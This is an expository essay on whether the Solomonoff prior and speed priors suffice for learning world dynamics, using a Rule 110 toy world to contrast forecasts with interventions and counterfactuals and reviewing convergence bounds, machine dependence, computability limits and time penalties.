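# Are the Solomonoff prior and speed priors adequate for learning how the world works?

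## Forecasting a history and knowing its laws

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to sequences of observations before any observations are made. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from, and each extra bit of program length halves the hypothesis's weight. Speed priors are variants that also give less weight to programs that take longer to run. Both belong to the theory of inductive inference, the study of reasoning from past observations to future ones, and there are theorems about how well both forecast. It is less clear whether a method that predicts everything we observe has learned how the world works, which is what people usually want from a science.

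A model of the world's dynamics has to cover the outcomes of actions that are never taken as well as those that are. An engineer deciding whether to close a valve wants to know what will happen if she closes it and what will happen if she leaves it open, but only one of those outcomes will ever be recorded. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that from a purely utilitarian point of view only the predictions matter and the models do not, because what counts in the end is the ability to make effective decisions. But predicting only the recorded outcome would not be enough for the engineer's decision.

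### Programs, complexity and the Solomonoff prior

A world's history is the full record of what happened in it, written as a string of bits. The theory concerns which programs could have printed that string.

A universal machine is a fixed computer that can imitate any other computer if its input begins with a description of that computer. The version suited to forecasting reads its program one bit at a time from left to right and writes its output the same way, without erasing anything. A program is the string of bits that the machine reads. A finite program can print forever by repeating the same instructions. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens this to physics, where stable laws keep acting on the present state.

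The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the universal machine U:

K(x) = the minimum of length(p) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers, one made up entirely of 9s and one with random digits. A one-line loop can print the first, but a program that prints the second has to contain every digit. Counting shows that most strings are like the second number. There are 2^100 strings of exactly 100 bits but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

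K(x) depends on the machine, but changing machines adds at most the length of an interpreter for the old machine, whatever x is, because one can put that interpreter in front of the old program. The interpreter can be long, however. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, there is some universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They exclude such machines by assuming a "natural" one, and admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". K(x) is also incomputable. Running more programs for longer can lower an upper estimate of K(x), but Zvonkin and Levin note in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* that one can't tell at any step whether the estimate has reached the true value.

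The Solomonoff prior uses all the programs that fit, and the shortest one merely counts for most. It gives a string x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer print x if any bits are cut from the end. Otherwise, it would count the same program repeatedly with different useless endings. If a fair coin toss determines each bit the machine reads, the chance of getting a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). M(x) is therefore the chance that a universal machine running on coin tosses prints something that begins with x. The hypotheses can also be probabilistic, because M(x) equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average over probabilistic hypotheses in which a hypothesis of complexity K has weight 2^(−K).

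The theory grew out of forecasting. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace it to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where Ray Solomonoff posed the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its first part. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wondered whether someone who saw a machine print the first part and then carry on would think the rest a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion ended there. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed prior probabilities for sequences based on the lengths of the inputs from which a universal machine produces them, but gave few rigorous results. Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework and proved that there is a universal assignment among all the probability assignments that a program can approximate from below. For any other assignment in this class, the universal one gives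 every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

If x is the record so far, the probability under M that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). This ratio considers only the programs whose output begins with x, and gives the share of their total weight that belongs to programs that print y next.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a speed prior as essentially a probability distribution that puts low probability on strings that no program can compute efficiently.

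### A toy world of 100,000 bits

We can illustrate these quantities with a small world of 100 cells in a ring, each holding a 0 or a 1. One coin toss per cell sets the first row. After that, the world is deterministic, and each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a table of eight entries specifies the whole law. This example uses Rule 110, one of the 256 possible tables.

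| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lower line, 01101110, is the number 110 written in binary, which gives the rule its name. Despite its simplicity, Rule 110 can in principle carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable pattern.

Here is one step worked by hand, on a ring of eight cells instead of a hundred, starting from the row 00010011. Because the row is a ring, cell 1's left neighbour is cell 8, which holds a 1. Cells 1 and 2 both hold 0, so the pattern for cell 1 is 100, and the table gives 0. Cell 2 has the pattern 000 and stays 0. Cell 3 has 001 and becomes 1. Cell 4 has 010 and stays 1, cell 5 has 100 and stays 0, and cell 6 has 001 and becomes 1. Cells 7 and 8 have 011 and 110, and both stay 1. The new row is 00110111.

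If the earlier ring of 100 cells runs until there are 1,000 rows, its history is those rows written one after another, 100,000 bits in all. The dynamics, or law, is the function that takes a state of the world to later states, here Rule 110 applied repeatedly. The initial condition is the state the law starts from, here the random first row.

A program that prints this history needs three ingredients:

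| Part of the program | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The rule table | 8 |
| The first row | 100 |
| Code that applies the table around the ring, row after row, and prints the result | about 200 |
| Total | about 308 |

The 200 bits are an assumption. The real figure depends on the universal machine, but 150 or 400 would make no important difference. The 100 bits for the first row are more certain, because coin tosses rarely produce a row that can be compressed much. With these figures, K of the history is at most about 308 bits, or 0.3 per cent of its length.

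In the sum for M, this program contributes 2^(−308), while a program that stores all 100,000 bits and copies them out contributes at most 2^(−100,000). Programs of intermediate length change the total little. Gács and Vitányi give a bound that places M(history) between 2^(−308) and roughly 2^(−291), ignoring constants, if 308 bits is the minimum. The forecast for row 1,001 therefore depends almost entirely on the shortest programs that fit the history, and the 308-bit program computes that row from row 1,000.

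### Forecasts, interventions and counterfactuals

That is a success at one of three tasks people have in mind when they talk about knowing how a world works.

A forecast is a probability for the next observation, given the observations actually made. In the toy world, for example, a forecast gives the probability of each possible value for the first cell of row 1,001, given the first 1,000 rows. The formula M(xy)/M(x) gives only probabilities of this kind.

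An intervention is a change imposed on a system from outside, after which the system runs on by its own laws. Suppose that when row 1,001 appears, somebody sets cell 50 of the ring to 1, whatever Rule 110 had put there, and we want to predict row 1,002. A forecaster can do very well for years without meeting such a case. In the standard example, a falling barometer needle is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Both facts follow from knowing how barometers work, though only the first shows up in the records of someone who never touches the instrument.

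A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in this history if something in it had been different. The standard example for the toy world is what would have followed if cell 50 of row 500 had held the opposite value. Rows 1 to 499 stay as they were, the cell flips, and the law applies again from there. A complete answer consists of rows 501 to 1,000 as they would have been, which is 50,000 bits that nobody has observed or ever will observe.

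Anyone who has the rule table can work out the answer. The ring of eight cells shows what the work looks like, with cell 5 of the first row flipped from 0 to 1:

| | As it happened | With cell 5 of row 1 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 00010011 | 00011011 |
| Row 2 | 00110111 | 00111111 |
| Row 3 | 01111101 | 01100001 |

The two versions differ in one cell of row 2 and in three cells of row 3. A difference can spread to the left by at most one cell per row. To the right it spreads more slowly, because under Rule 110 a cell's left neighbour matters only when the cell and its right neighbour both hold a 1. In the full ring, then, a flip in row 500 needs more than 50 rows to affect every cell. Some differences vanish altogether, because two different rows sometimes have the same successor. (A row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both lead to a row of all 0s.)

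There are as many possible rows before a step as after it, so if two rows share a successor, some other row has no predecessor. Row 500 with its cell flipped may be such a row, in which case Rule 110 could not have produced it from any first row. We should therefore read the question as being about a change made from outside, not about a different first row that leads to the flipped cell.

Using the forecasting formula M to predict what follows the altered record doesn't help either, because the flipped bit would count as a real observation. Two kinds of short program would account for it, and they are about the same length, since each needs some 16 bits to specify which of the 50,000 cells so far is the odd one. In one kind, the cell really changed, and row 501 follows from the changed row. In the other, the cell never changed and the program merely prints it wrongly, so row 501 is the same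 as before. The counterfactual is only about the first case, but M's forecast would mix the two.

In this toy world, interventions and counterfactuals require the same calculation, which is to change the state and then apply the law, because the world has no hidden parts and no chance after the first row. Suppose a coin toss after each row decided whether cell 1 changes its value. We would predict the effect of an intervention on a future row by averaging over the tosses that haven't happened yet. To work out what would have happened if row 500 had been different, we would keep the tosses that actually occurred. Someone who knows the rule table can infer those tosses from the record by finding the rows where cell 1 breaks the rule. Answering a counterfactual therefore requires everything needed to predict an intervention, plus knowledge of what happened on that particular occasion.

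### Where the doubt arose

The worry that a simplicity prior might manage the forecast but fail at the other two tasks came up in a dispute about inferring human preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had argued that a preference for simple explanations cannot by itself recover what a person wants from what the person does. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo objected that their argument, if it worked, would work just as well against using Occam's razor to find the laws of physics, which he took as a sign that something was wrong with the argument. Rohin Shah accepted the parallel. He agreed that one can predict future events with physics, but doubted that a law chosen only for its low Kolmogorov complexity and its fit to the data could be used to run counterfactuals. He was not much more confident in the speed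 prior.

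## What the Solomonoff prior guarantees about forecasts

The Solomonoff prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, and the main theorems about its forecasts follow from that fact. They hold for other mixtures too, so it's easiest to start with the general case.

### Mixtures, dominance and log loss

Take a list of hypotheses μ1, μ2, μ3 and so on, each of which gives a probability to every finite string x. Give each one a positive weight w, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture ξ gives x the probability

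ξ(x) = w1·μ1(x) + w2·μ2(x) + w3·μ3(x) + ...

Its forecast for the next bit is the same kind of ratio as M's. We get the same forecast by taking a weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts and updating the weights after each bit. To update them, we multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then rescale all the weights. If a hypothesis keeps giving low probabilities to the bits that occur, its weight soon becomes very small.

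No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wi·μi(x) for every string x.

This property is dominance, which Levin's universal assignment also has.

To get from dominance to forecasts we need a way of scoring them. Log loss charges a forecaster −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. The probability of a whole string is the product of the successive forecasts, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on x is −log2 of the probability of x. Dominance then gives

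total loss of ξ − total loss of μi = log2(μi(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log2(wi).

The difference on the left is the mixture's regret relative to μi. A hypothesis with weight 1/8 can beat the mixture by at most 3 bits in total, however long the string is. Sterkenburg (2026) emphasises in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds on every string, whatever produced it.

In the Solomonoff prior, a computable distribution μ of complexity K(μ) has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so the regret relative to μ is at most about K(μ) bits. (M has one oddity. Some programs print x and then fall silent, so M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 raises both, so it never increases the loss.)

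### The bound in the automaton example

M gives the history of the toy world a probability of at least 2^(−308), so its total loss over the 100,000 predictions is at most 308 bits, or about 0.003 bits per prediction. A forecaster that always gives each bit a probability of one half loses 100,000 bits. Any forecast that gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less loses at least 1 bit, so M can make at most 308 such forecasts.

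We can also get the same figure from the hypothesis "a hundred coin tosses for the first row, then Rule 110", which splits the loss into two parts. This hypothesis takes about 208 bits to write down, because it doesn't have to specify the first row. It loses 100 bits on that row and nothing afterwards, so M loses at most about 208 + 100 bits. Any forecaster loses at least 100 bits on average on the coin tosses. The other 208 bits are the most that M can lose because it isn't given the law at the start.

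Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 puts the guarantee in terms of squared error. Suppose the bits come from a computable distribution μ. At each step, compare M's probability that the next bit is 1 with μ's own probability, given the record so far. Then

the expected sum of (M's probability − μ's probability)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ).

The proof has two steps. First, M's expected regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits, and this regret equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts (the average extra log loss from using M's forecast when μ's is correct), summed over all time steps. Second, for a single bit, the squared difference between two forecasts is at most (ln 2)/2 times their divergence. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, give the bound as K(μ)·ln 2 because they add up the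 squared errors for every possible symbol. With only two symbols, the two squared errors are equal, so their sum and the bound on it are twice as large as for one symbol.

For the hypothesis with the random first row, K(μ) is about 208 and the bound is about 72. If we treat the entire history as fixed in advance, K(μ) is about 308 and the bound is about 107. The bound stays the same even if the automaton runs forever, so M's errors must shrink towards zero. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so a few could come very late.

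### What the theorem leaves out

The convergence theorem holds only if the data come from a computable distribution. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature isn't subject to the computability restrictions that apply to statisticians. The regret bound partly answers this, because it compares M with every computable forecaster on any string. If any such forecaster does well, M does nearly as well. Sterkenburg likens this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that we may be able to show that induction succeeds if any method does, even though we can't show that it will succeed.

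The theorem also counts errors only along the history that occurs. In the expected sum, each error is multiplied by the probability, under μ, of the record that came before it. A record that μ rules out has probability zero, so M's forecasts after that record contribute nothing. In the toy world, the record in which cell 50 of row 500 has the opposite value is one of these. We could replace M's forecasts for row 501 after the altered record with any others, and both bounds would stay exactly where they are. The same goes for the engineer who leaves her valve open, since no bound on forecast errors covers what M would have predicted had she closed it. (When somebody chooses some of the bits freely, the theorem needs further conditions, which a later section examines.)

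### Dependence on the machine

On a machine that needs an interpreter of c bits to run the 308-bit program, the bound rises to 308 + c. For a fixed pair of machines, c stays the same as the data grow, so the extra loss per prediction falls towards zero. But any actual record has a fixed length, and the choice of machine can make c as large as we like. If c is 100,000, M may lose up to 100,308 bits on the automaton's history, which is worse than assigning probability one half to every bit. Even with c = 0, the bound is useless for the first two rows, because they contain only 200 bits.

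The choice of machine can also change what M predicts. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, named after Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. An endless string of 0s has a shorter program than ten 0s followed by 1s on a natural machine, but a longer one on a gruesome machine.

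In the toy world, a grue-like law follows Rule 110 up to row 1,000 and a different table from row 1,001 on. On an ordinary machine, this law takes perhaps 30 bits more than plain Rule 110, for the second table, the number 1,000 and a little code, so its weight is about a billionth as large. But on a machine with the switch built in, plain Rule 110 needs extra bits instead. Both laws fit all 100,000 bits of the record, so M's forecast for row 1,001 depends on which machine we picked.

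Defenders reply that these disagreements disappear in the long run. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, up to a constant. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that two probability distributions that agree on which events have probability zero will almost surely converge as they receive the same data. ("Almost surely" means with probability 1 according to those distributions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors, there are still some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.)

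The reply doesn't help much at any particular time. Once row 1,001 follows Rule 110, the law that switches at row 1,000 is ruled out, but another machine could have a switch at row 2,000 built in. Neth accepts the long-run result for the sake of argument, but observes that it still gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after a finite number of emeralds.

One could instead use the data to help choose the machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts a second layer of weights over the machines and updates these weights on a set of observed sequences. It proves that the predictors built this way are exactly the Solomonoff priors. The excess loss is again at most −log2 of the weight given to the true source, so somebody still has to choose the weights over machines.

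### Incomputability and Putnam's argument

Like K(x), M(x) is incomputable, because no general method can tell which programs will never print another bit. We can approximate M(x) from below, but a forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and Sterkenburg proves that we can't approximate forecasts from below. The approximations still converge, but a later one may be less accurate than an earlier one.

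In 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal inductive logic, Hilary Putnam proved that no computable forecaster can learn every computable pattern. The defect is therefore not specific to Solomonoff's formula.

Suppose a program p makes the forecasts. We can build a sequence by running p at each step and writing down whichever bit p gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Since p is a program, so is this procedure, and the sequence is computable. But p never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit on every prediction, while a forecaster that knew the procedure would lose nothing. For instance, if p always gives both bits probability one half, the sequence is all 0s.

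This argument fails for M only because M isn't computable. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, because it would have to be computable and learn every computable pattern, and no method can do both. He doesn't think approximation gets around the problem. To get a forecast, one has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the method still can't be computed.

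A more modest guarantee survives, because the regret bound holds for small mixtures as well as large ones. For example, a mixture of all programs of up to 400 bits that print 100,000 bits within a billion steps is computable in principle, though far too slow to run in practice. It includes the 308-bit program, so its total loss on the automaton's history is at most 308 bits, the same bound as for M. Putnam's argument shows only that every computable mixture leaves out some computable patterns. Speed priors, the subject of the next section, handle this trade-off by giving less weight to programs that take longer to run.

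### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually answer two objections separately. They reply that all the priors converge when the objection is that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and that computers can approximate the prior when the objection is that nobody can compute it. Neth argues that these replies conflict.

Any usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, in which case Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer applies and the approximations may never agree. Neth also draws on a stronger 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one distribution gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement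 as they receive the same evidence.

If we accepted only approximations that all rule out the same sequences, we would be assuming more about the world than that it is computable. Solomonoff's approach was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

A referee raised a different objection to Neth, that M may be the agent's real prior and the approximations only tools for working out what it implies. If so, it doesn't matter whether the approximations converge. In reply, Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since it seems that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one.

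Neth's argument shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed, not that it will fail in practice. Sequences built to contradict a particular forecaster are artificial, and two approximations that both give reasonable weight to Rule 110 will soon agree about the toy world. But a cut-off on running time can also exclude natural patterns that take too long to compute. So anyone who uses an approximation has to defend both the machine and the cut-off, and can't rely on the convergence theorem to do so.

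### Whether the theorem supports Occam's razor

Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff induction partly by connecting it with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. They hold that the prior captures the razor, and that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. If the theorem also showed that the razor works, we would have a reason to trust simple laws.

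Sterkenburg argues that the proof doesn't justify preferring simplicity. It uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have a positive weight, not that shorter programs have larger weights. He also cites a theorem that replacing the fair coin that feeds bits to the machine with other random sources, such as a biased coin, gives the same family of priors. A program's weight then no longer depends only on its length, but the guarantees are the same. Every computable forecaster also corresponds to some way of encoding strings in which the strings it assigns high probability have short codes. In that sense every computable forecaster prefers simplicity, so the advice to prefer it is empty unless it specifies a code.

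A defender can correctly answer that the weights of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so only a few hypotheses can have large weights, and most hypotheses that take many bits to specify must have tiny ones. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses should get the large weights.

The weights do matter for a finite record. If the automaton's law has a weight of 2^(−208), the forecaster loses at most 208 bits in learning it. With a weight of 2^(−50,000), the guarantee allows a loss of up to 50,000 bits, half the length of the record. Giving short programs large weights therefore helps if the world's laws are short on the chosen machine. Sterkenburg's argument doesn't rule this out, but the theorem gives no reason to believe that the laws are short.

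### Approximate universal predictors

Several researchers have asked how much of the guarantee carries over to neural networks trained to predict the next symbol. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences from a universal machine, with limits on program length and running time. According to Young's summary, transformers, the type of network used in large language models, outperformed the other types. Transformers did worse on sequences of lengths that weren't in the training data, which Young attributes to the way they encoded positions.

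Genewein and colleagues explain why such training might approximate a mixture. Suppose we train a network on sequences of tosses from many coins with different biases. The sequences aren't labeled by coin, so the network has to infer the bias from the tosses so far. The forecaster with the lowest average log loss is exactly the mixture over coins, weighted by how often each coin appears in training. If programs generated the sequences instead of coins, the ideal result would approximate M.

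The match is exact only if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it. Genewein and colleagues cite a test of leading language models by Falck and colleagues, who found systematic violations of a condition that any Bayesian forecaster must satisfy on data whose order doesn't matter. They attribute these violations to the gap between the ideal mixture and practical models of finite capacity.

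Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study what a gap like this can do to the guarantee. Let η be the number of bits by which a predictor's expected total log loss exceeds the ideal mixture's, on sequences drawn from the mixture itself. In an environment μ with weight w, they prove that the predictor's total squared error, counted over both symbols, is at most about

1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

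The first term is the familiar guarantee, but the second can be very large. For the universal mixture, the second term grows like η·2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many environments this bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

Their proof relies on records that are improbable under the mixture, and we can apply the same idea to the automaton. We change M only when the first row matches our world's, making every later forecast one half. A typical row of 100 random bits has a probability of at most about 2^(−100) under M, and each altered forecast adds at most 1 bit of expected loss when that row occurs. Altering all 99,900 forecasts therefore makes η less than 10^(−24) bits, which is too small to detect in a test that averages over sequences from the mixture. In our world, though, the altered predictor loses 99,900 bits after the first row.

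The average result is much more favourable. If we draw environments according to their weights in the mixture, the predictor's expected total squared error exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η·ln 2. Li and Teng suggest this contrast helps explain how learned predictors can score well on average and still fail badly in rare environments.

They also show how to limit the excess error on a chosen family of environments. If a share λ of the training sequences comes from that family, the excess error averaged over the family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was in the original mixture. The automaton worlds with Rule 110 and a random first row have a combined weight of about 2^(−208). Giving them one per cent of the training sequences would reduce the factor multiplying η from about 2^208 to 100. This method requires knowing in advance which environments matter.

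Changing the universal machine can also magnify the gap. If the change alters each environment's complexity by at most c, the average bound contains a term of order 4^c·η. When c = 10, 4^c is about a million.

Li and Teng's paper is a preprint. They disclose that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them. The rare-record construction, at least, is simple enough to verify by hand.

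The published measurements don't test these bounds directly. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that even small networks could learn to compress several kinds of data well. Unlike large foundation models, though, they generally transferred poorly to kinds they hadn't been trained on. That fits the theory, since such data has little or no weight in the training mixture, but there could be other explanations.

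Better compression also wouldn't settle whether a network approximates M. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any sufficiently general predictor should exploit visible statistical regularities. Low log loss is therefore compatible with Solomonoff-like induction, but it doesn't establish that a network weights programs by their length.

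## Speed priors and what they imply about physics

The Solomonoff prior, M, does not account for running time. It gives the same weight to two programs of equal length that print the same history, even if one takes a second and the other a billion years. In *The Speed Prior*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M therefore assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that penalizes long running times as well as long programs.

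The thousand binary digits of π that begin at position 2^100 are an example. A program of a few hundred bits can compute them, because the number 2^100 is easy to write down, but the known methods need at least roughly 2^100 steps. For the thousand digits that begin at position 2^10,000, the program is hardly any longer, but no computer that could exist in our universe would finish running it. M still gives these digits a much higher probability than any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses would have, but a forecaster with limited time has no known way to predict them better than coin tosses.

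### From Levin's Kt to the FAST algorithm

Leonid Levin had already combined length and time in a single measure, Kt:

Kt(x) = the minimum of length(p) + log2(time p takes to print x), over all programs p that print x.

Doubling a program's running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its length. The penalty is logarithmic in running time because of how long it takes to search for a program without knowing which one to try. If we run all programs side by side and give each program of n bits a share 2^(−n) of the machine's time, a program of n bits that needs t steps finishes after about 2^n × t steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that number is n + log2 t. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) give the corresponding guarantee for any task where we can check a proposed solution. The search takes at most 2^n times as long as the best special-purpose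 solver, where n is the length of that solver. They note that this factor can be astronomically large, and argue that the value of learning lies in reducing it.

The FAST algorithm searches in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of n bits runs for 2^(i−n) steps.

| Phase | Steps for each 1-bit program | Each 2-bit program | Each 3-bit program | Each 4-bit program | Steps in the whole phase |
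|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | none | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | none | none | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | none | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64 |

FAST first completes an n-bit program that needs t steps in phase n + log2 t, rounded up. In the automaton example, the 308-bit program makes about 100,000 cell updates. If each update counts as one step, log2 of the running time is 16.6, and the history appears in phase 325 at the latest. By the end of that phase, FAST has run for more than 2^330 steps, so it is of theoretical rather than practical interest.

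Schmidhuber's prior, written S_Fast, gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i):

S_Fast(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x in phase i).

Up to a constant factor, this equals the sum of 2^(−2 × length)/time over all programs that print x, so S_Fast penalizes length twice. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes an equivalent coin-tossing procedure that shows why. A machine starts with a time limit of one step. Whenever it runs out of time, it tosses a coin; heads doubles the limit and tails stops the machine. Whenever it needs another bit of program, a coin toss supplies the bit and the limit halves. Each bit of a particular program therefore requires two favorable tosses, one to supply the correct bit and another to double the time limit back.

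Filan and colleagues dropped the second charge. Their prior is

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p)/(time p takes to print x) over all programs p that print x,

which differs from M only in the division by running time.

Schmidhuber defends such weights by arguing that if a machine generates our data, it probably has limited resources. He postulates that the strings no method can compute within t steps should have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt also meets this condition, because every term for such a string contains a factor of at most 1/t, and the remaining factors of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. They also prove that if some program prints the first n bits of the record within f(n) steps, then the share of the weight held by programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) shrinks toward zero as the record grows.

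### What the speed priors can predict

On the automaton's history, the total log loss is at most 308 bits for M, about 325 for S_Kt and about 632 for S_Fast, all tiny next to the record's 100,000 bits. The speed priors' bounds grow with the logarithm of the running time. If the automaton ran for a million rows, the program would take a thousand times as long, so each speed prior's bound would rise by about 10 bits, while the bound for M would stay at 308.

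Until 2016, nobody had bounds of this kind for S_Fast, except for data drawn from a similar prior. The theorems of Filan and colleagues concern sources that a computer can handle in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of n steps, where n is the length of the string. The condition is slightly weaker for random sources, where a polynomial-time computation only has to give the probability of each string up to a constant factor.

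| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | at most of order log n | at most of order log n |
| Extra loss on a random source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | open | at most of order √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior for an arbitrary string | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
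| Time to forecast a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in n | exponential in n |
| Polynomial time for every string | impossible | impossible |

"Extra loss" compares S_Kt with a forecaster that knows the true source μ, when each forecast can lose between 0 and 1. The exact bound is

loss of S_Kt − loss of μ ≤ 2D + 2√(D × loss of μ),

where D grows no faster than log n. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and we count wrong guesses. Over a million tosses, someone who knows the bias always guesses heads and expects 300,000 errors. If D were 100, S_Kt would make at most about 11,000 more, or roughly one extra error in every 90 tosses.

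S_Fast penalises length twice, which prevents a similar proof. On a typical record from a random source, S_Kt's probability is nearly as high as the true one, but the lower bound for S_Fast is only about the square of the true probability. For n tosses of a fair coin, the true probability is 2^(−n) and the bound is 2^(−2n), which allows an extra bit of loss on every toss and so guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that the stochastic result is false for S_Fast. The biased coin suggests how it might fail. If S_Fast's probabilities behave like the squares of the true ones, its odds for heads are 0.49 to 0.09, which gives heads a probability of 84 per cent instead of the true 70. S_Fast would still favour the likelier side, but with too much confidence.

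On the other hand, penalising length twice makes S_Fast much faster to compute. After k phases, the contributions that FAST hasn't found yet add up to at most 2^(−k), so we can soon stop. With S_Kt, long programs continue to matter, and the corresponding bound is only 2/(k + 1). To be sure of computing the value for the automaton's history to within one per cent, we would need about 640 phases for S_Fast and about 2^333 for S_Kt. Neither is practical. The entry "polynomial" in the table is also less encouraging than it looks, because it leaves out a constant factor of 2^(2 × length), which is 2^616 for the 308-bit program.

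The last row of the table comes from Putnam's argument, with polynomial time in place of computability. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt, another could print the sequence built to defeat it in polynomial time. The approximation would have to make only logarithmically many errors on that sequence, yet it would be wrong every time. Filan and colleagues remark that M and the speed priors each succeed on a certain class of sequences and therefore can't belong to that class.

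An older method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, runs in polynomial time. However, the user has to fix a time limit for the hypotheses in advance, and the method has no guarantee for sources that need longer. The speed priors don't require the user to choose a limit, but they are far too slow to use.

Speed priors still depend on the choice of universal machine, and in a way that M doesn't. Changing machines adds a constant to program lengths, as it does for M, but it can also raise the running time to a power, because Filan and colleagues require only that one machine can simulate another with polynomial slowdown. If the new machine takes t² steps where the old one took t, the time penalty in bits doubles, and the difference between the two penalties grows as the record gets longer.

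### How small the penalty is

For most purposes the penalty for running time is small. The automaton's 100,000 cell updates add 17 bits, about as many as it takes to specify one cell out of the 100,000. If each update took a hundred machine steps, the penalty would grow by 7 bits. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. The penalty for a program that ran for that many steps would be about 400 bits, the length of a 50-character sentence in an ordinary text file.

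A faster theory can therefore gain at most 400 bits over a theory that takes 10^120 steps, and it gains nothing overall if its extra program length exceeds that saving. The penalty also puts a program that stores the record at little disadvantage, because copying 100,000 bits takes about as many steps as computing them. This will matter when we ask how to split a history into a law and an initial condition.

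If all physical theories took between 10^100 and 10^140 steps to compute, S_Kt and M would almost always agree about which theory was most probable. Quantum mechanics doesn't fit in this range, at least on an ordinary computer.

### Quantum mechanics under a time penalty

Describing N classical particles that can each be in one of two states takes N bits. In quantum mechanics the particles can be entangled, meaning that no list of individual states captures their joint state. A full description contains 2^N numbers, one for every combination of the two states. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Quantum Mechanics?*, calls this "an exponentially larger state space for all of reality". It strikes him as far too drastic a fix for the instability of atoms in classical physics.

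The direct way to simulate the particles on an ordinary computer is to update all 2^N numbers at every step, which makes the time penalty about N bits. The penalty for 400 particles is already about the same as for Lloyd's 10^120 operations, and for a gram of hydrogen, with about 6 × 10^23 atoms, it would be more than 10^23 bits. Some quantum systems are much easier to simulate, but nobody has found a fast general method or proved that one is impossible.

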